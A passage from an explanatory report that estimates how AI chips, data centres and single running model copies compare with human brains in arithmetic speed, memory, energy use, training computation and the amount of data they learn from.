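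The missing word makes a large difference. Hilbert has also described the world's computing as equal to the maximum nerve impulses of 64 people. If he meant the same 6.4 × 10^18 instructions, then one brain's maximum is 10^17 impulses a second, and the two figures said to be in the same "ballpark" differ by a factor of 64. The 10^17 fits a count of spikes arriving at synapses, with 10^15 synapses each receiving a hundred a second. It cannot be the number of spikes that neurons fire, because each of the brain's 10^11 neurons would have to fire a million times a second.

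A brain does not have the energy to keep that up. At the average rates Carlsmith uses, 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arrive at synapses each second, so the computers of 2007 carried out at least 6,400 instructions for every spike in one brain. They would fall short of a brain only if modelling each spike took more than 6,400 instructions, and Carlsmith allows at most 100 FLOP for a spike's immediate effect. The extreme value would reverse the result, but it is based on the complexity of dendrites, whereas Hilbert and López used a count of nerve impulses.

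The AI chips running at the end of 2025 could do about 5,000 times as many operations a second as the general-purpose computers of 2007. At the maximum of 10^17 impulses a second per brain, they equal 320,000 brains, compared with 64 for the 2007 computers. The two totals are not strictly comparable, because one counts 8-bit arithmetic on specialised chips and the other counts instructions on general-purpose processors. According to USC Today, general-purpose computing capacity grew by 58 per cent a year before 2007. If that growth had continued until 2025, the total would have reached 2.4 × 10^22 instructions a second, slightly below the peak speed of the AI chips alone.

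It is also fairer to compare the world's AI chips with everybody's brains than with one person's, which means multiplying each working value by about 8 billion. At the low value, the AI chips running at the end of 2025 had about 40 per cent of humanity's combined computing power, and the extrapolated stock for the end of 2026 roughly equals it. At the central value, the 2026 stock has only about 1 per cent. AI can therefore have far more computing power than any individual but, on most estimates, far less than humanity as a whole.

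### One running copy of a model

The popular claim is usually about something smaller, such as a chatbot that gets a question wrong. The relevant figure is then the computing power needed to run one copy of the model, which is fairly easy to estimate.

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. To produce a token, it needs two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each parameter it uses. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only these "active" parameters count:

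FLOP per token ≈ 2 × active parameters

As a hypothetical example, take a model with 10^11 (100 billion) active parameters that writes 50 tokens a second:

2 × 10^11 × 50 = 10^13 FLOP/s

This copy's computing power equals one brain at the low value, a hundredth of a brain at the central value, and a ten-thousandth at the high value. The popular claim holds up much better here than it does for chips or data centres, because this copy uses less arithmetic than a brain at three of the four working values. At the same speed, a model would need 10^13 active parameters to match the central value and 10^15 to match the high value, which is about the upper estimate for the number of synapses in the brain.

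The result depends on how fast the model writes. At five tokens a second, closer to the pace of speech, the same model would need only 10^12 FLOP/s. Its answers would take longer but be just as good, so a low rate of computing does not by itself make a system less capable.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule of two FLOP per parameter ignores attention, the process by which a model uses earlier parts of a text. In each layer, the model compares the current token with every earlier one and then combines information from those that match best. Each token takes the form of a list of numbers, and the length of the list is the model's width. Both steps need one multiplication and one addition for each number in the list, for every earlier token:

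Attention FLOP per token ≈ 4 × layers × width × earlier tokens

Suppose the hypothetical model has 100 layers and a width of 10,000, a shape that fits about 10^11 parameters.

| Earlier tokens | Attention, FLOP per token | Parameters, FLOP per token | Total at 50 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 × 10^9 | 2 × 10^11 | about 10^13 FLOP/s |
| 100,000 | 4 × 10^11 | 2 × 10^11 | 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s |
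| 1,000,000 | 4 × 10^12 | 2 × 10^11 | 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s |

Attention adds little arithmetic when the text is short. With a million tokens, about the length of several long novels, it accounts for nearly all the arithmetic and raises the total about 20-fold. Even then, the total is only a fifth of the central value. Many models also limit how much of the earlier text some of their layers attend to, which reduces the arithmetic.

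The model has to read its input before it writes anything. It can process many input tokens at once, so it computes much faster while reading than while writing. Reading a document of 100,000 tokens takes at least 2 × 10^16 FLOP, at two FLOP per parameter per token. A Blackwell chip at peak speed would need about four seconds. During those seconds, the single copy would run at five brain-equivalents on the central value, then drop to a few hundredths of one as it wrote its reply.

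Some models also write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which increases the total computation but not the rate. The hypothetical model would take about 17 minutes to write 50,000 tokens of reasoning and would use 10^16 FLOP, not counting attention. A brain would do that much computation in ten seconds at the central value, or in about 17 minutes at the low value.

A developer can raise the rate of computation by running many attempts at the same problem in parallel and keeping the best. With a hundred attempts at once, the hypothetical model would use 10^15 FLOP/s, which is the central value for one brain. Whether that counts as one system or a hundred depends partly on how "system" is defined, as with Shiller's hundred virtual friends on one cluster.

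### Why a data centre is not one mind

A Blackwell chip at peak speed could do enough arithmetic to run 500 copies of the hypothetical model, and Colossus 2 could do enough to run about 220 million. The real numbers would be lower because each copy also needs memory for its conversation.

These copies would share the same parameters, but one copy could not use what another had worked out unless a program passed the text between them. An operator also could not combine them into one copy that thinks 220 million times as fast, because a model usually needs each token before it can calculate the next. Extra chips therefore speed up a single chain of reasoning only to a limited extent. They are much more useful for serving more users or running more attempts.

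Colossus 2 is further divided among three users, according to Epoch AI's data: its owner SpaceXAI, the coding company Cursor and the AI developer Anthropic. But a large part of a data centre does work as one machine at times, most clearly during training, when thousands of chips adjust a single set of parameters.

The number of AI systems in the world therefore depends on how much computing each one uses. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that at most nearly 2 billion AI agents, copies of a model that carry out tasks by themselves, could soon exist if they run on models that need little computing. Epoch AI also estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy. The estimate was about 500 times smaller when it assumed that each worker needs 10^15 FLOP/s, the central value for a human brain.

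Teams of agents that exchange messages are an intermediate case. They can divide a large job, and together they may do more arithmetic per second than a brain does under any of the first three working values. How much this helps depends on how well the job splits into parts. A search through a thousand possible drug molecules can gain a great deal from a thousand extra agents, but a long proof whose steps each rely on the one before may gain little.

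### Who has the computing power

Countries and companies also share the world total unevenly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that 72 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips that China makes itself.

Cottier and Bye used satellite images to estimate the capacity of one of China's largest sites, Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units on the buildings and estimated how much heat these could remove, which indicates how much power the computers inside can draw. They excluded one zone because its buildings had too little cooling for powerful AI chips. That left four buildings with an estimated capacity of 286 megawatts. Three showed signs of operation, such as spinning fans and what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower.

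They then used Huawei's sales over time to estimate which chips would fill the buildings. They estimated that about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910B chips were in operation, or 81,000 H100-equivalents. This is about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2. Their 90 per cent confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 3 to 13 per cent of Colossus 2. They searched for larger Chinese data centres and found only two likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

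Horinger has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a peak speed of 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP/s. That equals 160,000 brains at the central value and 1,600 at the high value, but only about a sixth of a brain at the extreme value. The gap between Horinger and Colossus 2 affects which of them exceeds a single brain only if the brain needs close to 10^21 FLOP/s. The gap matters far more for how many copies of a model each site can run and how quickly it can train new ones.

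China falls short because its chips are slower and it has fewer of them. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. Smuggling makes up some of the difference. *What you need to know about AI chips*, by Epoch AI, gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. This implies that China has roughly 2 million H100-equivalents, or 4 million brains at the central value.

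By Epoch AI's best guess, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million of the 16 million H100-equivalents running worldwide at the end of 2025. That is less than 8 million brains at the central value. Developers also have to divide their chips between research, training and serving customers, so no single model can use them all.

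## Are memory, data movement and energy tighter limits than arithmetic?

A chip often falls short of its peak FLOP/s because its circuits have to wait for data. In a brain, the synapse that stores a connection's strength also applies it to the incoming spike. An ordinary computer stores parameters in separate memory and has to move each one to the arithmetic circuits before using it. Computer scientists call this the von Neumann bottleneck, a term that Riaz, in *Could brain-inspired computers run on the same amount of power*, traces to John Backus in 1978.

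### Why a fast chip can write slowly

Suppose a model with 10^11 parameters, all of them active and stored at one byte each, runs on a single Nvidia B200. By Nvidia's specifications, this chip has up to 192 gigabytes of memory and can read about 8 × 10^12 bytes from it per second. To write one token in one conversation, the chip has to read every parameter once, or 10^11 bytes:

8 × 10^12 ÷ 10^11 = 80 tokens per second

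The arithmetic takes far less time. At 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, the B200's peak of 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough for 25,000 tokens a second. At 80 tokens a second, the chip does only 1.6 × 10^13 FLOP/s, or 0.3 per cent of its peak. That peak is five times the central value for a brain, but in this conversation the chip runs at less than 2 per cent of the brain's value. Faster arithmetic would not help, but the chip could produce tokens faster if it had faster memory, if each parameter were stored in half a byte, or if the model were split across several chips that each read their own share.

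Operators recover some of the lost arithmetic by serving many users at once, because the chip can read a parameter once and use it in every conversation. But each conversation also needs its own stored data. A model with 100 layers and a width of 10,000 keeps two lists of 10,000 numbers per layer for every earlier token, or about 2 megabytes per token. A conversation of 1,000 tokens then takes up 2 gigabytes, all of which the chip has to read for each new token. At 50 tokens a second, reading the parameters uses 5 × 10^12 of the 8 × 10^12 bytes per second. The remaining 3 × 10^12 is enough for 30 conversations, although the chip can do the arithmetic for 500. Many models store much less per token and can serve more conversations, but memory is still often the limit.

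The imbalance predates the B200. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* quotes the AI writer Jacob Cannell, who noted that chips of around 2022 could do about 1,000 low-precision operations for every byte they fetched, while older processors could do about one. The B200 can do about 600 per byte.

Slow memory only delays a model's answers and raises their cost. Too little memory is more serious because it limits how large a model the machine can run.

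### How much does a brain store?

If each synapse stores 4.7 bits, then 10^14 to 10^15 synapses store about 59 to 590 terabytes. If synapses have only two possible strengths, as some work suggests, 10^14 of them store 12.5 terabytes. Current models are smaller. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released openly in 2025, has about 10^12 parameters, or one terabyte at one byte each. The leading American companies do not publish the sizes of their models.

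By this measure, memory is a much tighter limit than arithmetic. At the central value for the brain's FLOP/s, a fifth of a B200 matches one brain, but storing a brain's synapses takes between 65 and 3,000 of these chips. Colossus 2 has the arithmetic of 2.2 million brains at the same central value, but if its chips have as much memory per FLOP/s as a B200, it could store the synapses of only about 140 to 6,800 brains.

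In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Steven Byrnes argues that counting synapses greatly overstates what a brain has learned. He guesses that GPT-3, a 2020 language model with 175 billion parameters, would fit into 100 gigabytes with little loss, and that it holds 100 times as much information as any person about things like grammar, celebrity gossip and insects. A person's share of such knowledge would then fit into about one gigabyte. Byrnes thinks this knowledge occupies at least a tenth of the cortex, so the whole cortex would hold about 10 gigabytes, or a little under 10^11 bits. As a check, he calculates that this equals learning 100 bits a second for 25 years, which seems, if anything, too high.

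On this estimate, a brain stores about a thousandth of a bit per synapse. Byrnes suggests that the figure is so low because the brain stores and processes information in the same place. A piece of knowledge used in a thousand different calculations may therefore need a thousand synapses. The visual cortex, for instance, probably has to learn to detect edges separately for each patch of the visual field, while an image-recognition program can store one edge detector and apply it everywhere.

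Byrnes therefore gave a 75 per cent chance that a gaming computer of January 2023 could run an AI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed, once people had learned how to build such an AI and spent a few years making it efficient. The computer's graphics chip, an Nvidia RTX 4090, performs 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s and reads 10^12 bytes a second, so it could read all 10 gigabytes a hundred times a second. Byrnes adds that people probably use only a small part of what they know at any one moment, since they often need a reminder to recall something.

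| What is stored | Approximate size | B200 chips needed to hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Learned information, Byrnes's first estimate | 10 gigabytes | 1 |
| Learned information, his revised upper limit | 100 gigabytes | 1 |
| A model with 10^12 one-byte parameters | 1 terabyte | 6 |
| 10^14 synapses at 1 bit each | 12.5 terabytes | 65 |
| 10^14 synapses at 4.7 bits each | 59 terabytes | about 300 |
| 10^15 synapses at 4.7 bits each | 590 terabytes | about 3,000 |

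Byrnes revised his estimate in June 2024, after a reader reminded him of people with exceptional memories. Kim Peek reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word, which might take 3 gigabytes even with efficient compression. Byrnes was now comfortable only with a limit of 100 gigabytes, more than an RTX 4090's memory can hold. He also acknowledged that he had blurred the difference between useful information and storage capacity. A learner may need far more capacity than it ends up using, because it has to keep track of many possible explanations before discarding the wrong ones. He kept his 75 per cent, partly because he thinks this tracking is rarely needed once a system has learned. But he says one of the most likely ways he could be wrong is that synapses are the right thing to count after all, and that human-level AI needs 10 to 100 terabytes.

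Cannell objects that a compressed memory takes more computation to use. A program that stores an edge detector once still has to apply it everywhere in the image. He adds that graphics chips come near their peak speed only when they use each fetched number many times, whereas a brain-like network uses most of its synapses once per spike. If 10^14 spikes arrived at synapses each second and each required one byte, the network would need to fetch 10^14 bytes a second, which is the memory bandwidth of a hundred RTX 4090s.

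Byrnes replied that, if Cannell were right, the brain should get more thinking out of each FLOP than GPT-3 does, and that the reverse seems true. He estimated that GPT-3 uses 3 × 10^11 FLOP to process a token and learn from it, and that the language areas of the cortex use 3 × 10^12 to think for a third of a second. Cannell used a lower figure for the brain and a higher one for GPT-3, and found the two about equal. The disagreement therefore depends on the brain's FLOP/s. Byrnes's memory estimate is weak evidence, because it depends on a guess about how much more GPT-3 knows than a person. But if it is roughly right, today's largest models already store more than a person has learned.

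### What large brain simulations have run into

Brain simulations can't use Byrnes's shortcut, because they have to represent the synapses themselves, and each synapse takes more than a few bits. A program has to record which neuron each synapse leads to, and identifying one of 86 billion neurons takes 37 bits. A brain needs no such record, because its neurons are physically connected. The 10,000 terabytes that Izhikevich lacked work out to ten bytes for each of 10^15 synapses.

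IBM's simulation of a network on the scale of a cat's cortex used even more memory per synapse. According to *AHaH Computing*, the network had a billion neurons and 10 trillion synapses, and the simulation ran on 147,456 processors with 144 terabytes of memory, or about 14 bytes per synapse. The processors drew 2.9 megawatts. Simulating a human cortex in real time with the same technology would take more than 7 gigawatts, as much power as 350 million brains use. *AHaH Computing* attributes this power demand to the traffic between memory and processors, which grows with the number of values the simulation has to keep updating.

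In a later project using graphics chips, simulating more synapses required more memory and more communication between chips. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022) describes a simulation with up to 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 chips, or about 3.4 billion synapses per chip. At that density, a brain with 10^14 synapses would need about 29,000 chips. The team also simulated smaller networks of 1.5 billion neurons, varying the number of synapses per neuron from 100 to 1,000. To store the added synapses, the team had to raise the number of chips from 100 to 1,000, and the chips then spent more time exchanging spikes.

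In *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), the team reduced traffic between chips by distributing 15 billion neurons across 1,000 chips so that each chip had to send spikes to fewer others. This balanced communication against computation and made the simulation more efficient. The team also expected that its smaller networks could reach 5,000 synapses per neuron if it accepted a slower simulation.

The 2026 simulation by Feng and colleagues, with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, suggests that storage is no longer a barrier for a large enough supercomputer, at least at the lower estimate of the number of synapses. At IBM's 14 bytes per synapse, the simulation would need 1,400 terabytes, the memory of about 7,500 B200s. Colossus 2 has several dozen times that much memory.

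### Energy per operation

A brain uses about 20 watts, and a B200 chip uses about 1,000, as much as 50 brains. At peak speed, the chip performs 5 × 10^12 FLOP per joule. The equivalent figure for a brain is its estimated FLOP/s divided by 20 watts, so the comparison depends on which estimate one uses.

| Working value for the brain | Brain's FLOP per joule | Power B200s would need to match it | Which is more efficient? |
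|---|---|---|---|
| Low (10^13 FLOP/s) | 5 × 10^11 | 2 watts | The chip, by 10 times |
| Central (10^15) | 5 × 10^13 | 200 watts | The brain, by 10 times |
| High (10^17) | 5 × 10^15 | 20 kilowatts | The brain, by 1,000 times |
| Extreme (10^21) | 5 × 10^19 | 200 megawatts | The brain, by 10 million times |

These figures overstate the chip's efficiency in use. When it generates text for a single conversation at 80 tokens a second, it may do as little as 1.6 × 10^10 FLOP per joule, which is less efficient than a brain even at the low value. Data centres also use power for cooling and other equipment. Huawei's Horinger site would do 5.6 × 10^11 FLOP per joule at peak if it drew its full 286 megawatts, which is about the same as a brain at the low value and about a ninetieth of a brain at the central value. The site's figure would be somewhat higher if only the three buildings that appear to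 be running drew power.

People have used the energy gap to argue that human-level AI is a long way off. In 2015 the physicist Lawrence Krauss claimed that a computer with the abilities of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, about half of what humanity uses, and that closing the gap would take about 120 years. Sandberg calculated that 10 terawatts would power 4 × 10^20 operations a second, since computers at the time used an average of 25 nanojoules per operation. That is more than most estimates for the brain. He wrote that assuming a speed for the brain and calculating an energy requirement from it "will give you any answer you want".

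Even if Krauss's implied figure for the brain were right, B200s could reach it with about 80 megawatts, 125,000 times less power than he claimed. Most of that reduction predates recent progress. The best graphics chip Sandberg mentioned already used 600 times less energy per operation than the average computer. The B200 uses 200 times less than that chip, partly because it works with less precise numbers.

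*The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* similarly argued in 2023 that AI far beyond human ability would need more energy than civilisation can supply, at least on present-day chips. It illustrated this by comparing a 12-watt brain with Frontier, then the fastest supercomputer, which used 21 megawatts to perform 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s. But at the central value of 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, Frontier has the arithmetic of about 1,700 brains, and B200s could match each of those brains with 200 watts. Energy would rule out such AI only if it needed vastly more computing than a brain, or if the brain's computing power is close to the extreme value.

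The cost of electricity is also a weak limit on a single system. Byrnes points out that a machine using a thousand times as much power as a brain would need about $2 of electricity an hour, at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. Most employers would pay that for a system as capable as a person.

### Where the energy goes

Much of a chip's energy goes to moving numbers. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites an estimate that adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 20 femtojoules, while fetching them from memory can take 1.3 nanojoules, about 64,000 times as much. The B200's memory must be more efficient than this, because reading 8 × 10^12 bytes a second at 1.3 nanojoules per pair of numbers would take 1,300 watts, more than the whole chip uses. At 20 femtojoules each, one joule would be enough for 5 × 10^13 additions. That matches the brain's efficiency at the central value,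 so at that value the chip's disadvantage could come mostly from everything it does besides arithmetic.

Brains have a similar problem. Levy and Calvert estimated in *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (2020) that long-distance communication in the cortex uses more than 20 times as much energy as computation. In the 2021 version, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, they lowered the figure for computation to 0.1 watts and put communication at 3.5 watts, 35 times as much. They counted only energy that cells had already converted into ATP, which is one reason the two figures add up to far less than the brain's 20 watts.

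The ratio depends on Levy and Calvert's definition of computation, which counts spikes as communication. A small energy budget also doesn't imply that the cortex does little computing. Levy and Calvert found that neurons use about 10^8 times more energy for computation than the physical ideal. The brain may be efficient because it has to move so little data. According to figures Sandberg quotes, transmitting a spike at one synapse takes about 10^-14 joules. Fetching two numbers from memory takes 1.3 nanojoules, as much energy as 130,000 such transmissions.

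### What brain-inspired chips have achieved

Neuromorphic chips, whose designs are partly based on the brain, are meant to save this energy. They put memory next to the arithmetic circuits or inside them, and many do work only when something changes, much as a synapse acts only when a spike arrives. They could be useful for simulating neurons and for running AI models, but success at one is not evidence of success at the other.

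Chik (2026), in *Chinese team’s brain-mimicking chip ‘up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU’*, reports that researchers from Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences built a memory chip that also runs a neural network. The chip, which received much attention in July 2026, reconstructed the folded surface of a brain in less than half a second. The team found that this was 50 to 478 times faster than systems using Nvidia's A100. Surgeons could use such a reconstruction to navigate during an operation. But the chip reproduced the brain's shape, not the activity of its neurons. The work did not test general AI either, and it is weak evidence of how well such a chip would run a language model.

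A B200 is also about seven and a half times as fast as an A100 at arithmetic, so if the task speeds up in proportion, the new chip's lead would shrink to between 7 and 64 times. That is still large but typical of specialised hardware. Sandberg expected chips built for one purpose to save a factor of ten to a hundred over general-purpose ones.

Products on sale so far do narrow jobs. Riaz describes cameras whose pixels respond only when the scene changes, which lets them use a fraction of the power of an ordinary camera and follow fast motion without blur. The Australian company BrainChip sells a low-power neuromorphic processor for cameras and sensors. Riaz expects such chips to work alongside graphics processors rather than replace them, because graphics processors are very good at the dense, repetitive arithmetic that most AI models need. A chip that saves energy by skipping inactive neurons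 saves less on a model that uses all its parameters for every token.

### Power for billions of brains

Energy is a much tighter limit on how much AI the world can run than on what one system can do. The world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That is an average of 55 gigawatts, enough to power about 2.8 billion human brains. All 8 billion human brains together use about 160 gigawatts.

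Much of this electricity goes on other services, such as storing files and streaming video. Enlit reports that the agency expects AI-focused data centres to triple their use to 465 terawatt-hours by 2030, which implies about 155 terawatt-hours in 2025. That is an average of 18 gigawatts, or the power of nearly 900 million brains. At the central estimate of the brain's computing power, the AI chips running at the end of 2025 had the peak arithmetic speed of 32 million brains. At the low estimate, the figure is 3.2 billion. So worldwide, too, whether chips or brains are more efficient depends on which estimate is used.

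According to the IEA, the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, and handling every conventional internet search as a simple AI text query would take less than 4 terawatt-hours a year. But reasoning, video and work by agents can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer, so total use is still growing quickly. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that electricity use by all data centres rose 17 per cent that year, while the world's electricity demand grew by 3 per cent.

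The International Energy Agency's latest projection, from November 2026, is that data centres will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030. That is an average of 114 gigawatts, as much power as 5.7 billion brains use. The projection comes from a scenario based on governments' stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, reports that the agency also warned of strain on electricity grids and disruption to equipment supplies, and called for more investment in grids.

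Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, puts the projected capacity of 93 large AI sites at around 50 gigawatts and identifies power grids, not chips, as the bottleneck. Some American developers are building their own gas power stations to avoid the wait for a grid connection. The IEA calculates that, for reliable power, they would have to build 30 to 70 per cent more generating capacity than they need, and gas turbines are themselves in short supply. Data centres are also hard to supply because their servers' power use can rise or fall by more than half of rated capacity within a second, so operators need batteries to smooth the demand.

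But chips are also scarce, partly because high-bandwidth memory is in short supply. AI chips such as the B200 use this fast memory to hold a model's parameters. The IEA reports a shortage and expects it to last until at least the end of 2027.

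## Does AI need more computation to learn than a person does?

By the age of 32, a person has lived for a billion seconds. In that time, the brain performs 10^22 FLOP at the low working value, 10^24 at the central, 10^26 at the high and 10^30 at the extreme. These totals include the computation used for breathing, walking and sleeping, so each is an upper limit on the amount used for learning.

### Training runs measured in lifetimes

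The largest training run in Epoch AI's summary of its database is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra apparently took more. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a New York Times estimate of nearly an octillion (10^27) calculations. The same series gives 1.8 × 10^19 for GPT-1 in 2018. At the central value, one brain could do the arithmetic for GPT-1's training in five hours, but would need about 30,000 years for GPT-6 Astra's.

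Some leading models take less. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took considerably less. The figure includes the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Vladimir Nesov noted in a reply that the largest Claude models could still have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of them.

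For an openly released model, anybody can do the calculation. Training takes about six FLOP per active parameter per token: two to make a prediction, as in inference, and about four to work out how to correct the parameter. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 uses 32 billion of its 10^12 parameters for each token. The forum comment *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* gives 15.5 trillion training tokens for a model trained with MuonClip, the method Moonshot developed for Kimi K2. The total is:

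6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.55 × 10^13) ≈ 3 × 10^24 FLOP

| Training run | FLOP | Lifetimes at the low value | Central | High | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 3 × 10^24 | 300 | 3 | 0.03 | 0.000003 |
| Upper limit for most 2026 Claude models | 10^26 | 10,000 | 100 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 50,000 | 500 | 5 | 0.0005 |
| GPT-6 Astra | about 10^27 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.001 |

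At the low and central values, training Kimi K2, Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra each took more computation than a person uses in 32 years. At the high value, Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra still did, but Kimi K2 and most of the Claude models did not. At the extreme value, even GPT-6 Astra's training equals 12 days of one brain's activity.

The figures for the models are rough too. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, warns that Epoch AI's indirect estimates can be off by up to a factor of 30, and that almost none of the past year's leading models has any estimate. An error that large would put Grok 4 anywhere from 17 to 15,000 lifetimes at the central value, and from a sixth of a lifetime to 150 lifetimes at the high value. The totals also leave out the experiments that come before a big training run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that companies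 use a lot of computing power to find out which training recipes work best.

### A child's words and a model's

The gap in data is much wider, and it does not depend on estimates of the brain's speed. Children hear roughly 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by the age of 12. A token is about three-quarters of a word, so Kimi K2 trained on about 12 trillion words, 140,000 to 480,000 times as many as a child hears by that age. Reading does little to close the gap, since someone who read for two hours a day over 20 years, at 250 words a minute, would add about 220 million words. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant* (2026) describes trillions of words as typical for current models.

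In the BabyLM Challenge, a competition held since 2023, researchers train language models on child-sized amounts of text. The main track allows 100 million words, and a smaller one allows 10 million. The limit is based on children, who acquire language from fewer than 100 million words, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025). The standard training text includes speech to children, film subtitles, children's stories and Simple English Wikipedia.

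The third round, in 2025, also limited repetition. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, explain that a child does not hear the same sentence hundreds of times, so a model in the main track could process at most a billion words, or ten passes through the text. The results were good on grammar and much weaker elsewhere. On BLiMP, which tests whether a model finds a grammatical sentence more probable than a nearly identical ungrammatical one, some entries came close to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that Meta had trained on trillions of words. On GLUE, a set of tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, every entry scored lower than people. On a test of everyday world knowledge, every entry scored below 60 per cent, when guessing would score 50. Another study presented at the same workshop found that models trained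 on 100 million words fell well short of children at noticing when a speaker breaks the unwritten rules of conversation, for instance by saying something irrelevant.

Progress has been uneven. In the 100-million-word track, no new entry beat the previous year's winner, which the organisers reused as a baseline. The baseline scored up to 63.0 on the language tasks, while the best new entry scored 58.4. In the 10-million-word track, one entry beat the baseline, scoring 58.3 against 57.3.

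The 2026 round added a track in which models learn English, Dutch and Chinese together. By May, the best English BLiMP score in that track was 80.75 per cent, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026). The same paper presents a French-only model that scored 85.97 per cent on a similar test of Quebec French, though the two tests contain different sentences.

### Less text, but more computation per word

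BabyLM models use very little computation. The 2025 baseline has about 120 million parameters and processed 1.6 billion tokens, which takes about 10^18 FLOP. By the central estimate, a brain does more than 300,000 times as much computation in 12 years, and by the low estimate it does about 3,000 times as much. These models train on about as much text as a child encounters but use far less computation, so their failures don't show what a model could learn from 100 million words if it used as much computation as a brain does.

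Training Kimi K2 took about 2.6 × 10^11 FLOP per word. By the central estimate of the brain's computing power, the brain of a 12-year-old who has heard 84 million words has used 4.5 × 10^15 FLOP per word, about 18,000 times as much. Most of that went on things other than language, but even if only 1 per cent served language, the child's brain used 180 times as much per word as Kimi K2. By the low estimate, the two used about the same amount. A brain may therefore do far more computing per word than a model does, and current AI may be making up for shallow processing with an enormous amount of text.

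### What comes in through the eyes

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, thinks that comparing words misses most of what a child learns from. In a 2024 post he calculated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours. Each eye has about a million optic nerve fibres, and he allowed ten bytes a second for each:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 fibres × 10 bytes ≈ 10^15 bytes

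At the time, a large language model was trained on about 10^13 tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10^13 bytes. By this count, the child had taken in 50 times as much data as the model. The result is sensitive to the data rate assumed for each optic nerve fibre. In later talks, LeCun used one byte a second, which gives about 10^14 bytes for the child, roughly the same as the training text for a large model at three bytes per token.

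If children needed visual data to learn language from so few words, children born blind should fall far behind, because they receive none. Campbell, Casillas and Bergelson (2024) compared the vocabularies of 40 blind children, aged two on average, with those of more than 6,500 sighted children. The blind children were about half a year behind on average, but they used the same kinds of words. Blind children even learn verbs of seeing. In a study from the 1980s, Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman told a blind three-year-old to "look up", and she raised her hands, while sighted children wearing blindfolds raised their faces.

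A child can evidently learn language without the visual data in LeCun's calculation. A weaker version of his argument still holds, because blind children hear, touch and move. Each ear has about 30,000 nerve fibres. At ten bytes a second per fibre, the two ears would deliver about 3 × 10^13 bytes by the age of four, as much as a large text corpus. Speech also carries tone and timing that a transcript leaves out, and children hear it while the things it refers to are nearby. The vocabulary study also did not test common sense about the physical world, which interests LeCun at least as much as grammar.

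Attempts to give models the same advantage have not worked so far. BabyLM ran a track for models that learn from captioned pictures, but *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) reports that no entry beat the organisers' baselines, and the 2026 round has no separate track for such models. This is weak evidence against LeCun's view, because captioned photographs are a poor substitute for years of looking around. Charpentier and colleagues also suspect that the ready-made image data they supplied held the models back. NeurIPS's *The BabyVLM Workshop* (2026) announces a new competition for models that learn from images and text, and its organisers treat the gap between such models and infants as an open problem.

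### How much can evolution have taught the brain in advance?

One explanation for the gap is that a baby does not start from nothing. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, argues that most animal behaviour is innate. A colt walks within hours of birth, too soon for any learning method to deserve the credit. Deer mice of one species, raised by foster mothers of another, still dig the burrows of their own species. In Zador's view, an animal's brain is the product of two nested processes, evolution over generations and learning within a lifetime. Training an artificial network has to do the work of both, so he suggests that "supervised evolution" would be as good a name for it as supervised learning. (Some forecasters have tried to count evolution's own computation as part of the cost of building AI.)

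But evolution can only pass on what fits in the genome. The human genome has about 3 × 10^9 letters, each worth two bits, so it holds less than a gigabyte. Zador compares this with the information needed to list the brain's connections. Naming one neuron out of 10^11 takes 37 bits, and there are about 10^14 synapses:

10^14 × 37 = 3.7 × 10^15 bits

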